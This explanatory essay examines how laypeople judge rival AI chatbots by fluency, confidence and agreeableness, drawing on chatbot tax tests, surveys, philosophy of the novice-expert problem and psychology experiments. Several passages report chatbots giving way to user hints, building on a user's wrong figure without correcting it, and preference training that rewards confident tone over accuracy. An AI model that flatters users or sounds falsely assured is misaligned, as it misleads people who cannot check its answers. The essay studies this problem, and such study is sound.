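# Fluency, confidence and agreeableness as misleading cues when laypeople compare AI systems

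## How laypeople compare AI systems they cannot check

A growing number of people ask AI chatbots about health, money and politics, and many of them are laypeople on the subject they ask about. A layperson, or novice, is someone who lacks the knowledge to check an answer in a particular field, so a surgeon can be a layperson about pension law. When two chatbots disagree, a layperson has to judge them by visible features such as how well each answer reads, how sure it sounds, and whether it agrees with what they already thought. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied how far these features lead people toward or away from the more accurate system.

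In an everyday example from the personal-finance blog The Finance Buff, the blogger asked the free versions of four chatbots to work out the 2026 federal income tax of an invented taxpayer, a single 63-year-old woman. She has $30,000 from Social Security, $10,000 from interest and retirement-account withdrawals, $37,000 from dividends and long-term capital gains, and $1,000 from municipal bonds. She pays $4,400 into a health savings account and gives $1,500 in cash to charity. ChatGPT answered $325, while Claude, Gemini and Grok each answered $1,910. The blogger's own tax calculator gave $1,640, so all four were wrong.

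Someone without that calculator would have had two figures almost $1,600 apart and little basis for choosing between them, since all four chatbots followed the same correct sequence of steps. Going with the majority would not have helped, because the three systems that agreed on $1,910 had all missed a new deduction for cash donations. The blogger then mentioned having "heard" of such a deduction, and told ChatGPT that another system disagreed with it about Social Security. All four revised their answers. ChatGPT, which had been furthest off, now reached $1,640, as did Claude. Gemini and Grok moved to $1,411, and Gemini did not correct its mistake when the blogger questioned the step behind it. A layperson would find it hard to tell whether a system that revises its answer has corrected itself or given way to a hint.

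One question on one blog is not enough to estimate an error rate, but a somewhat larger test found a similar mixture of right and wrong answers. In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock describes how three staff members of the consumer-finance site NerdWallet each put seven questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, producing 63 transcripts. The chatbots got nearly everything right on three questions from a practice exam for tax preparers. On open questions about a particular person's affairs, the answers varied from one tester to the next, and the wrong ones sounded as assured as the rest. The errors included a standard deduction that was off by nearly $3,000 and a claim that $10,000 of overtime pay was not deductible when it was. The testers used the default versions, and stronger ones may have done better, but a layperson would still have had no way to tell the right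 answers from the wrong ones. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the general difficulty the novice-expert problem, which is how a layperson can justifiably decide which of several rival experts to believe.

### How many people ask chatbots for advice

In February 2026, 24% of American adults used chatbots every day and 51% did not use them, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*.

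Health is the best-documented kind of advice. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, with 25% using them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. College graduates are more likely to use chatbots this way (44%) than people with no education beyond high school (23%). The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) put monthly use at 29%, up from 17% two years earlier. The only worldwide figure is OpenAI's own count, cited in the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), of more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

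Fewer people ask AI about money. In a Gallup poll, three-quarters of Americans had looked for financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had used AI (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). That is roughly one adult in seven. The poll covered 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in spring 2026 (Morga, 2026, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*).

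Estimates of how many people use AI for politics depend heavily on the question asked. In a September 2026 poll, shortly before the midterm elections, 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was larger when the survey firm Verasight asked in March about politics in general. In its *Views on AI in elections*, about 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so more than two in five did at least sometimes, and 24% used them to fact-check something they had seen or heard.

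Only 20% of American adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, according to *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC.

### The cues

A cue is an observable feature of an answer that a reader takes as a sign of its quality. Fluency is how natural and easy to read a text is. Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, which depends partly on words such as "certainly" or "may" and partly on precision. When NerdWallet's testers asked chatbots to estimate a tax bill, one gave "~$32,267" and another "tens of thousands". The more precise answer sounds better informed, though both could have been correct.

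An AI system is well calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how likely its answers are to be right. If it sounds 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and ninety are right, it is well calibrated; if only sixty are right, it is overconfident. A reader can see how confident a single answer sounds, but needs a record of many answers to judge calibration.

The easiest cues to count are length in words and formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. A long answer may contain more information, or it may only look carefully prepared.

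An answer agrees with the user when it endorses what they believe or assume, and it is warm when its tone is friendly and attentive. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism, so agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. It can be hard to tell from a single exchange whether agreement is sycophantic. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes how the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". The allowance, which is the amount a British saver may put into a tax-free account each year, is actually £20,000. ChatGPT gave confident advice without correcting the error. It may have lacked the right figure or followed the user's lead. Either way, a saver who believed the allowance was £25,000 would not have noticed the mistake.

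Readers cannot tell whether a sentence is true just from how fluent, confident, well laid out or kind it is. These features may still correlate with accuracy, because people who know a subject can often write about it clearly and tend to know the limits of their knowledge. Readers also interpret the same cue differently. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes a more sophisticated reader who treats appropriate hedging as a sign of a careful source and unvarying confidence as a reason for suspicion.

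### Cue use and cue validity

A cue misleads people when they rely on it more than its validity warrants. Cue validity is how well a cue separates accurate answers or advisers from inaccurate ones, and cue use is how much weight people give it. To show that confidence misleads people, for example, a study needs evidence of both. Evidence that readers prefer confident answers is not enough, because confident answers might be more accurate.

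Suppose a lay reader sees many pairs of answers, one right and one wrong in each, and the more confident answer is right in 60% of pairs. Always picking the more confident answer then beats tossing a coin, so confidence is a useful cue. It does harm if the reader treats each pick as nearly certain and skips a second opinion that would have been worth getting. It also does harm if it replaces a better cue. If the answer whose cited source exists were right in 80% of the same pairs, a reader who went by confidence alone would be right 20 percentage points less often than one who checked the sources.

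Psychologists use a lens model to compare how strongly each cue correlates with the truth and with the judge's verdict. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this for language models that had to judge whether hotel reviews were truthful. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful. But length had a correlation of only .03 with the truth, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The most valid single cue was the rate of first-person pronouns, at −.33 (the minus sign gives only the direction), and the models did not use it. The judges were machines, so the numbers do not describe human readers, but they show that a judge can rely heavily on a worthless cue while neglecting a fairly good one.

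Studies often show that people misjudge AI text without showing which cue misled them. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), participants who had no information about where a text's claims came from failed to distinguish true text from hallucination, meaning content that a model had made up. The paper suggests that they may have judged whether the text sounded professional rather than whether it was true. That is plausible, but their failure alone does not show it. To test the explanation, an experimenter has to change the fluency and keep the facts the same.

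Asking people directly is not a reliable way to learn which cues influence them. When AP-NORC asked what matters in information, 71% rated an explanation of how it was gathered extremely or very important, and only 21% gave that rating to whether it contained information they agree with. These answers reflect the cues people approve of, which may differ from the cues that influence them, and researchers can find out only by observing people's judgments and choices.

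### Ratings, choices and reliance

Studies of cue use measure three different things. In some, participants see a single chatbot and rate how credible or how good it is. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports such an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Each of 477 participants asked one question of what they believed was a new health assistant, which gave them false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. Participants rated the more conversational version as more credible, even when the false claims were as extreme as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

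In other studies, participants choose between two systems or two answers. The rest measure belief (whether participants accept an answer's claims) or reliance (whether they act on it). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) divides this further into scepticism, verification and reliance, since a person may doubt an answer without checking it, or use it while still in doubt. One trivia experiment it surveys measured reliance by whether people took the model's answer or looked it up themselves.

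A result on one of these measures does not determine the results on the others. People who rate an answer on its own have nothing to compare it with. Two chatbots could both score eight out of ten when rated separately and still split a side-by-side comparison four to one, because people notice the difference in layout only when they see the answers together. A choice shows which answer a person prefers, but not whether they believe it. Both $325 and $1,910 were wrong answers for Jill's tax, so anyone who had to choose between them would have picked a wrong one, perhaps without trusting either.

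How much people say they trust AI also differs from how much they rely on it. In the Gallup survey, 18% of those who looked for financial guidance had used AI, while only 3% of all adults had a great deal of confidence in its expertise, according to Kemp. People may use a source for reasons other than trust. For example, 28% of American adults told Kikuchi and colleagues that they use chatbots to get health information quickly, and 22% said they do so because it costs little or nothing.

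*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar gap in an experiment. Participants judged whether AI-generated answers were true, using the source document, retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. They trusted the explanation no more than the other aids. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more when an explanation came with them, and when the answer was a list or a summary, they also relied on it more. A questionnaire only about the explanation would have missed this effect.

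### Preference votes and preference training

A preference vote is a user's choice between two answers shown side by side, usually without the systems' names. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a public French government website. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two models, continues the conversation if they like, and votes for the one they prefer. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. By February 2026, the site had gathered more than 250,000 votes on a pool of 104 models.

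To turn such votes into a ranking, compar:IA uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. The model gives each system a strength and calculates the chance that system A beats system B as A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. For example, a system of strength 3 should win 75% of its votes against one of strength 1. The strengths are chosen to best fit all the votes, so the ranking can include two systems that were never compared directly.

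Hiding the systems' names removes reputation as a cue, but voters still see the style of the answers. Voters don't record their reasons, so a preference for the more accurate answer counts the same as a preference for the better-looking one. Termignon and colleagues accordingly describe their ranking as a record of relative preference, not of performance at particular tasks. The site requires no account, which makes it easier for ordinary users to take part but limits what anyone can learn about them, including whether a voter knew the subject. Visitors also choose the questions. Health accounts for 3.2% of the topic labels and law for 3.5%, so a system's high place in the overall ranking may depend little on its answers in either field.

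Developers also use people's votes to train the systems. Preference training means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods strengthen whatever earned the preference, whether that was accuracy or a confident tone. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* argues that this kind of training has already separated cues like a confident tone from what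 once made them informative.

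## What philosophers advise novices who must choose between experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The modern discussion of this question starts from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which responds to the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Hardwig held that people who trust the right expert gain knowledge but have no good reasons of their own for the trust. Other philosophers had replied that people may accept what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Goldman points out that this rule doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can believe both, so the novice needs evidence about the experts themselves.

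Goldman's novice has no opinions about the disputed subject, or none they trust enough to rely on. The novice also lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large store of true beliefs about a field and the skill to use them to answer new questions, so a person can have the reputation of an expert without being one.

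Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. He asks whether novices can make similar checks on people who claim to know a subject.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

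- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning people who assess expertise, including the degrees and licences they award
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman shows that counting how many other experts agree with an expert can mislead a novice. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if a thousand followers agree with the guru, their agreement gives the novice no new evidence about whether the guru is right.

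He makes the point exact with probability theory. Evidence should move a novice's belief in a hypothesis H according to the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. When expert X believes H and expert Y believes it too, the ratio for the two together is:

[P(X believes H, given H) ÷ P(X believes H, given not-H)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

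The second bracket is what Y's agreement adds. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in it are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The bracket also equals 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not X is right. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

For example, suppose a novice is undecided about a claim, and an expert, X, accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If X accepts the claim, the novice's confidence should rise from 50% to 80%. If a second expert who is equally reliable and fully independent also accepts it, confidence should rise to about 94%, while the agreement of a thousand blind followers of X would leave it at 80%. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger group whose members copy one another. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because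 the people who award a degree approve candidates who have mastered the methods and facts they themselves consider fundamental.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to notice, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

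Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, but a novice who cannot judge answers in a field seems unable to count how many of an expert's past answers were right. Goldman responds by distinguishing esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess, from exoteric statements, whose truth the novice can. A statement can change from one to the other over time. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, someone who could not say how to repair an air conditioner can tell afterwards whether the repair worked. Many such questions have countless possible answers, so an expert who keeps getting them right is unlikely to be guessing. Novices who have identified a few such experts can extend some trust to the people those experts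 train or recommend.

Novices often have no track record to consult. A juror cannot investigate the past performance of two expert witnesses, and may have little to judge them by except what they say in court.

### Dialectical superiority

An expert's argument consists largely of esoteric statements. Novices cannot tell whether these statements are true, and are badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Novices can therefore rarely gain what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, which requires them to be justified in believing the premises and to see that the conclusion follows. Goldman argues that they can still gain indirect argumentative justification, by inferring from the way an expert argues that this expert knows more than the rival and so is more likely to be right.

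The sign to look for is dialectical superiority, meaning that one expert does better in the exchange of arguments. Goldman describes this pattern in the abstract, so here is an invented example. Two engineers, Ruth and Paul, disagree in front of a town council about whether a bridge has to close. Paul cites a load test, and Ruth answers that load tests do not detect metal fatigue. Paul cites the original design calculations, and Ruth answers that they assumed a different grade of steel. Ruth then presents her own evidence, a set of strain measurements and a comparison with a bridge that failed. Paul has no answer to either. The councillors cannot check any of these claims, and for all they know Ruth's replies are mistaken. But they can see that only Ruth has answered her opponent's arguments.

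The councillors infer that the best explanation of the one-sided exchange is that Ruth has more information about the bridge or is better at using it. They then infer that this greater expertise makes her conclusion more likely to be true. Either inference could be wrong, and Goldman calls dialectical superiority a non-conclusive indicator. It justifies the councillors in believing that Ruth probably has better reasons than Paul, but not in believing her premises.

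Goldman says that he does not mean debating skill. He considers whether quick, smooth replies are a further sign of expertise, since an expert who answers at once may have met the objection before and thought it through. But he regards this as far weaker evidence and warns that it is "problematic", because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial court systems. Goldman's advice therefore depends on the novice being able to separate the fact that Ruth answered Paul from the impression that she answered him well.

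His conclusion about novices in general is mixed. He thinks that their position is often daunting but that justified choices are sometimes possible.

### Coached experts and debaters who can say anything

Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that coaching is a bigger problem than Goldman allows. He focuses on what he calls strategic expertise contexts, in which an expert knows much more than the listener, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give some reason for doubt. Patients, clients, voters and car owners are often in this position. They need to know whether the person is an expert, whether a rival is a better one, whether the expert sincerely believes what they are saying, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Even a perfect test of expertise would leave the last two questions unanswered.

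Goldman warned that polish can mislead novices, and Guerrero objects that rebuttals can too. A novice cannot judge the content of a reply, so a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when the expert has no real answer. If Paul had hired such a coach, he could have said something technical about the strain measurements, and the councillors would have thought the contest was even.

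Grundmann's handbook chapter *Experts* describes a dilemma for novices who judge experts by their performance in debate. Novices can observe whether someone raises objections and answers questions, but a quack may do this as well as an expert. The ability to raise good objections and give correct answers would be a reliable sign of expertise, but it takes an expert to recognise it. Grundmann concludes that performance in debate deserves no substantial weight.

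Grundmann illustrates this with a German television debate from January 2019 on whether nitrogen oxides are harmful at levels below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, was quick-witted and appealed to common sense. If such small amounts were toxic, he had argued, regular smokers would die within months. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann argued awkwardly, citing numbers and many studies. According to press reports the next day, the debate left the audience confused. Yet Wichmann was an established researcher on the subject, and Grundmann reports that the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared his view. Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides. The better talker was therefore the weaker authority, but the case may not count against Goldman's own test, because Grundmann describes the speakers' manner and not which of them left the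 other's points unanswered.

In some debates, the worse-informed side may have the advantage. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, imagines a scientist debating someone who believes the Earth is flat. The scientist's main arguments are few and well known, so the flat-Earther can prepare a plausible-sounding reply to each. The flat-Earther's own arguments do not have to be sound, so there could be almost any number of them, and the scientist cannot prepare for them all. A novice who counts unanswered points may well decide that the flat-Earther won.

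These philosophers in effect disagree about Goldman's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the better expert comes out ahead in a one-sided debate as the worse one. If the ratio is 3, an undecided novice who sees such a debate should be 75% confident that the winner is the better expert. If coaching makes both outcomes equally common, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't help the novice tell which expert is better. If Harris is right about flat-Earth debates, the ratio there is below 1, and the novice would do better to side with the loser. The ratio surely varies with the subject and with who has paid for preparation, but these philosophers argue from examples and none of them has measured it.

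### The feeling of understanding

A novice may also be drawn to the expert whose account makes the most sense. The philosopher David Matheson proposed that novices look for experts who can fit separate pieces of evidence into one coherent whole. Harris objects that conspiracy theorists are often good at seeming to do this. They start from small anomalies, such as the American flag appearing to flutter in photographs from the Moon, and connect them in a story that leaves nothing unexplained, while an honest expert may have to admit that some of the evidence does not fit.

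C. Thi Nguyen offers a more general explanation of why such stories are attractive. In a conversation with the philosopher Johnny Brennan in The Philosopher, he discusses what he calls hostile epistemology, the study of how people's surroundings exploit weaknesses in their thinking. People have limited time and attention and too much information, so they reason in a hurry and take shortcuts, which others can exploit.

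Nguyen's essay *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) examines one of these shortcuts. Nobody can investigate a question forever, so people tend to stop when the matter feels clear to them. This feeling is a reasonable signal in ordinary life, because someone who really understands a subject finds it easier to sort cases, see connections and explain things to others. But a manipulator can design a set of ideas to produce the same feeling, and has an advantage because the ideas do not also have to be accurate. People then stop asking questions before they reach the flaws.

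A novice misled by a coached expert may still feel unsure and look further, but one who feels that they now understand the matter has lost the motive to check.

### More hopeful proposals

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can make reliable judgments about which scientists to trust. She recommends three checks. She assesses expertise by ranking people from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the field concerned. She assesses honesty by looking for warning signs such as conflicts of interest, faked data and quotations taken out of context. She assesses what she calls epistemic responsibility by asking whether people answer to others who know the subject, for example by submitting their work to peer review.

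One of her signs of irresponsibility, "dialogic irrationality", is related to Goldman's dialectical superiority but more modest. It means repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to the refutation. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving to the top of the head. The denier then repeats that there are no transitional fossils. Even a novice who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

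Anderson acknowledges that this test is easy to pass. If the denier had replied that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, the reply would have been false but would still have passed, because it would have had the form of a rational response. A novice can therefore use the test to identify people who ignore their critics, but not those who invent an answer, as Guerrero's coach would teach them to do. The test is still useful when someone has not invented an answer, and being more fluent does not help a speaker pass it.

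Anderson also gives less weight to individual contests between experts than Goldman does. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few scientists dissent. To show that laypeople can do this, she searched the web for "global warming" and followed the first links, which led to a survey of research papers. In that survey, 75% of the papers endorsed or assumed that humans are changing the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She attributes the public's continuing doubts to irresponsible media, social circles divided along party lines, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values. She thinks people can judge experts but are often not disposed to do so.

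Brennan argued in 2020 that novices find Anderson's criteria harder to apply than she suggests, and that people who already hold mistaken opinions need the criteria most but are the least likely to apply them correctly. One of his examples is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan considers him an expert speaking outside his field, but asks how a novice would know that. He recommends that novices assess their own reliability in judging experts, as well as the experts themselves. Brennan described himself as optimistic with reservations, but in a later exchange hosted by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, he agreed with two critics that he should be less optimistic.

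### Differences between novices

Brennan's point about mistaken novices suggests that no single piece of advice will suit everyone. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) argue in *Non experts* that Goldman and most of his successors assume a competent novice, who lacks specialist knowledge but judges everything else accurately. Such a novice can tell who won an exchange and read a list of credentials correctly.

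Real novices may misjudge content, perhaps because they have had little education or are overconfident in what they already believe. They may also misjudge sources, for example because they dislike an expert's politics. Some do both. Goldman's indirect justification requires competence with content, at least enough to recognise which remarks are replies to which, while checking credentials and interests requires competence with sources. A person could therefore be good at using one of Goldman's kinds of evidence and bad at using another.

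Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also consider the problem from the expert's side, using a simple model of a competent, well-meaning expert who can send the public only one message. The message is either complex and accurate or simple and inaccurate. The model assumes that people respond as follows:

| Type of novice | Complex, accurate message | Simple, inaccurate message |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons well, trusts the expert | Accepts | Ignores |
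| Reasons well, distrusts the expert | Ignores | Rejects |
| Reasons poorly, trusts the expert | Ignores | Accepts |
| Reasons poorly, distrusts the expert | Rejects | Ignores |

Suppose that 60 people in 100 reason well, and that half of each group trusts the expert. The complex message wins over 30 people and alienates 20, while the simple one wins over 20 and alienates 30. If only 40 reason well, the figures reverse and the simple message does better. These numbers are hypothetical, but the model shows how an honest expert could have a reason to give a simplified and partly wrong answer. A novice therefore cannot take simplicity as a sign of either mastery or deceit.

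### Whether the criteria can create trust

The most sweeping criticism comes from Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria point to real differences between good and bad experts, and that people already use them, but he denies that novices can use them to settle the disputes in which they most need help. Dialectical superiority, he argues, filters out only people who are unfamiliar with the issue or unskilled in argument. In a long-running dispute such as that over climate change, both sides can supply speakers who know the issue and argue well. He even says that well-prepared debaters should outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He offers no measurements to support this prediction about audiences.

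He finds similar problems with the other criteria. Climate sceptics can admit that most scientists disagree with them and blame groupthink. All scientists rely on colleagues to some extent, so to answer the sceptics with Goldman's test of independence, a novice would have to judge whether climate scientists do so too much. Only someone who knows the field can judge that. Credentials do not settle the matter either, because the sceptics have had distinguished allies, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Each side can also accuse the other of financial motives.

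Even a visible track record may be weaker evidence than it seems. If a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads and the car then brakes well, the owner has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads but still does not know whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy adds that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually consulted it already and the dispute has ended, so the disputes that last tend to be those in which the record itself is contested.

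Levy compares the novice's position with epistemic trespassing, in which experts judge questions outside their own field. Philosophers generally regard such judgments as unreliable. If a virologist's training does not equip her to decide whether a lockdown does more good than harm, he asks, how could someone with no relevant training decide which of two rival specialists is right about it?

In Levy's view, people use the criteria for choosing experts to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor from one of them, and someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people those institutions endorse. Both reason in the same way, and the one who goes wrong usually does so because they started out trusting the wrong institutions. Checking credentials more carefully would not help that person. Levy advises people to "trust well", but concedes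 that this advice may not be very useful.

Goldman's best reply is probably that novices can sometimes see for themselves that an expert was right, as when a predicted eclipse occurs or a repaired air conditioner blows cool air. They don't need to trust any institution first. They could come to trust experts through such observations, then extend that trust to the experts' students and colleagues. Levy grants that track records help in some everyday choices, so the disagreement is mainly about how widely novices can use this method. It is more useful in car repair than in economics or history, where novices can seldom check whether an expert was right.

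Several of the critics conclude that novices need better institutions more than better advice. Grundmann wants laypeople to treat membership of the scientific community as a minimum sign of expertise and then follow the consensus within it, unless they learn that the community has suppressed dissent or tolerated fraud. Levy points to the trade associations and regulations that grew up when buyers could no longer know every seller personally, and wants equivalents that make reliable sources easier to recognise. Guerrero proposes a public database of experts' credentials, past successes and failures, and any history of misleading statements. A court or a newspaper could survey a hundred qualified people drawn from it at random, which would make it harder to pick a witness for their charm. The database would need a neutral body to run it and funding that did not corrupt it, and Guerrero acknowledges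 that both would be hard to secure.

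## Psychology experiments on confident and fluent human advisers

Goldman warned that audiences can mistake polish for expertise, but neither he nor his critics tested this. Psychologists have tested it, mostly with human advisers, eyewitnesses or single printed sentences, and researchers have since varied the same cues in chatbots. In the most informative experiments, psychologists change how fluent a message is, or how sure its source sounds, without changing how often it is right, so any effect on people's judgments is unwarranted.

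### Ease of reading and judged truth

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many influences on how fluent a message feels, including print contrast, font, handwriting legibility, recording clarity and the familiarity of a speaker's accent, all of which can make a false message feel fluent too.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) made statements easier or harder to read by changing only the colour of the text. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" were true, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected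 by chance, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often than chance. The experiment measured belief in single statements with no author, so trust in a speaker cannot explain the result.

The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a much larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues put at 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. The usual explanation for both effects is that people take ease of processing as a sign of truth, and statements they have met before are easier to process. This rule works fairly well for someone who mostly hears true statements, because the familiar ones will then mostly be true, but it fails when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth, such as the color of the ink.

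The effect of fluency may also depend on the setting. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people respond to how easy something is to process compared with what they expected or have just seen. Someone who reads only well-written text may therefore hardly react to good writing, but may react more to a smooth answer when it appears next to a clumsy one.

### Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations

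An explanation can also seem better than it is because it contains impressive but irrelevant material. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, such as the tendency to assume that other people know what we know. Each description came with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. The researchers added a remark about the brain that had no bearing on the logic to half of the explanations. People with no training in neuroscience found explanations more satisfying when they included the remark, especially when the explanations were bad. Students on a neuroscience course were also misled, but experts were not.

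Other researchers have replicated this result. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists three later papers, by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, Rhodes and colleagues, and Rhodes and Shah, that found the effect with text alone. A separate and more famous claim, that pictures of brains persuade people, has less support. Farah and Hook found little evidence for it in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, and they point out that a brain image may convey information, which would give people a good reason to find it persuasive. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues compared explanations with no neuroscience, irrelevant neuroscience, and irrelevant neuroscience plus a brain image. The irrelevant neuroscience text raised the ratings, and adding the image did not raise them further.

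These studies asked people to rate how good a single explanation was. *Deconstructing the seductive allure* also had people choose between two, which is closer to the position of a novice with two advisers. They usually picked the good explanation over the bad one, but not when only the bad one mentioned the brain. People also rated longer explanations as more satisfying, and length and neuroscience had separate effects.

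### Easy science texts

Technical detail made explanations more satisfying in those experiments, but plain language can mislead people too. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) had laypeople read articles about scientific claims, some written for the general public and some for experts. The Psychologist reported that readers of the popular articles agreed more with the claims and felt surer that they understood the issue. Though not completely sure, they were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Scharrer and her colleagues call this the easiness effect.

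Their explanation is that jargon and detail remind readers how complicated a subject is. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, the popular articles contained limited information, yet the researchers thought such texts may leave readers feeling that they have "a fairly complete picture". This resembles the false clarity that Nguyen describes. Besides being easier to read, however, articles for the public usually leave out qualifications and competing findings that articles for experts include, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from fluency alone.

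In a preregistered online experiment, 1,467 lay readers rated short research summaries that varied in how easy they were to read and how scientific their style was. A more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy, but making the text easier affected neither rating. Ease may therefore influence readers mainly by raising their trust in their own judgment.

### The confidence heuristic

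Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. The advisers estimated the chance that each of a series of invented stocks would rise, and the students saw whether it did. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other always predicted the same direction as the first, but with 15 percentage points more confidence. For example, if the first gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the second gave it 80%. Both were right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks.

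Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment they believed he had been right more often. Price and Stone concluded that people use a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that the surer adviser knows more and is right more often.

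People may also prefer the overconfident adviser partly because that adviser's forecasts are closer to the truth more often, an explanation that *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) takes from earlier work by Keren and Teigen. In a simplified example, the calibrated adviser always says 75%, the overconfident one always says 90%, and both are right on 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident adviser is closer to the truth on those 18 stocks, and the calibrated one on only the other six.

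But the overconfident adviser's misses are worse. A standard way to score forecasts is to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, then square it and average over all the forecasts:

- calibrated adviser: 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² ≈ 0.19
- overconfident adviser: 0.75 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.90² = 0.21

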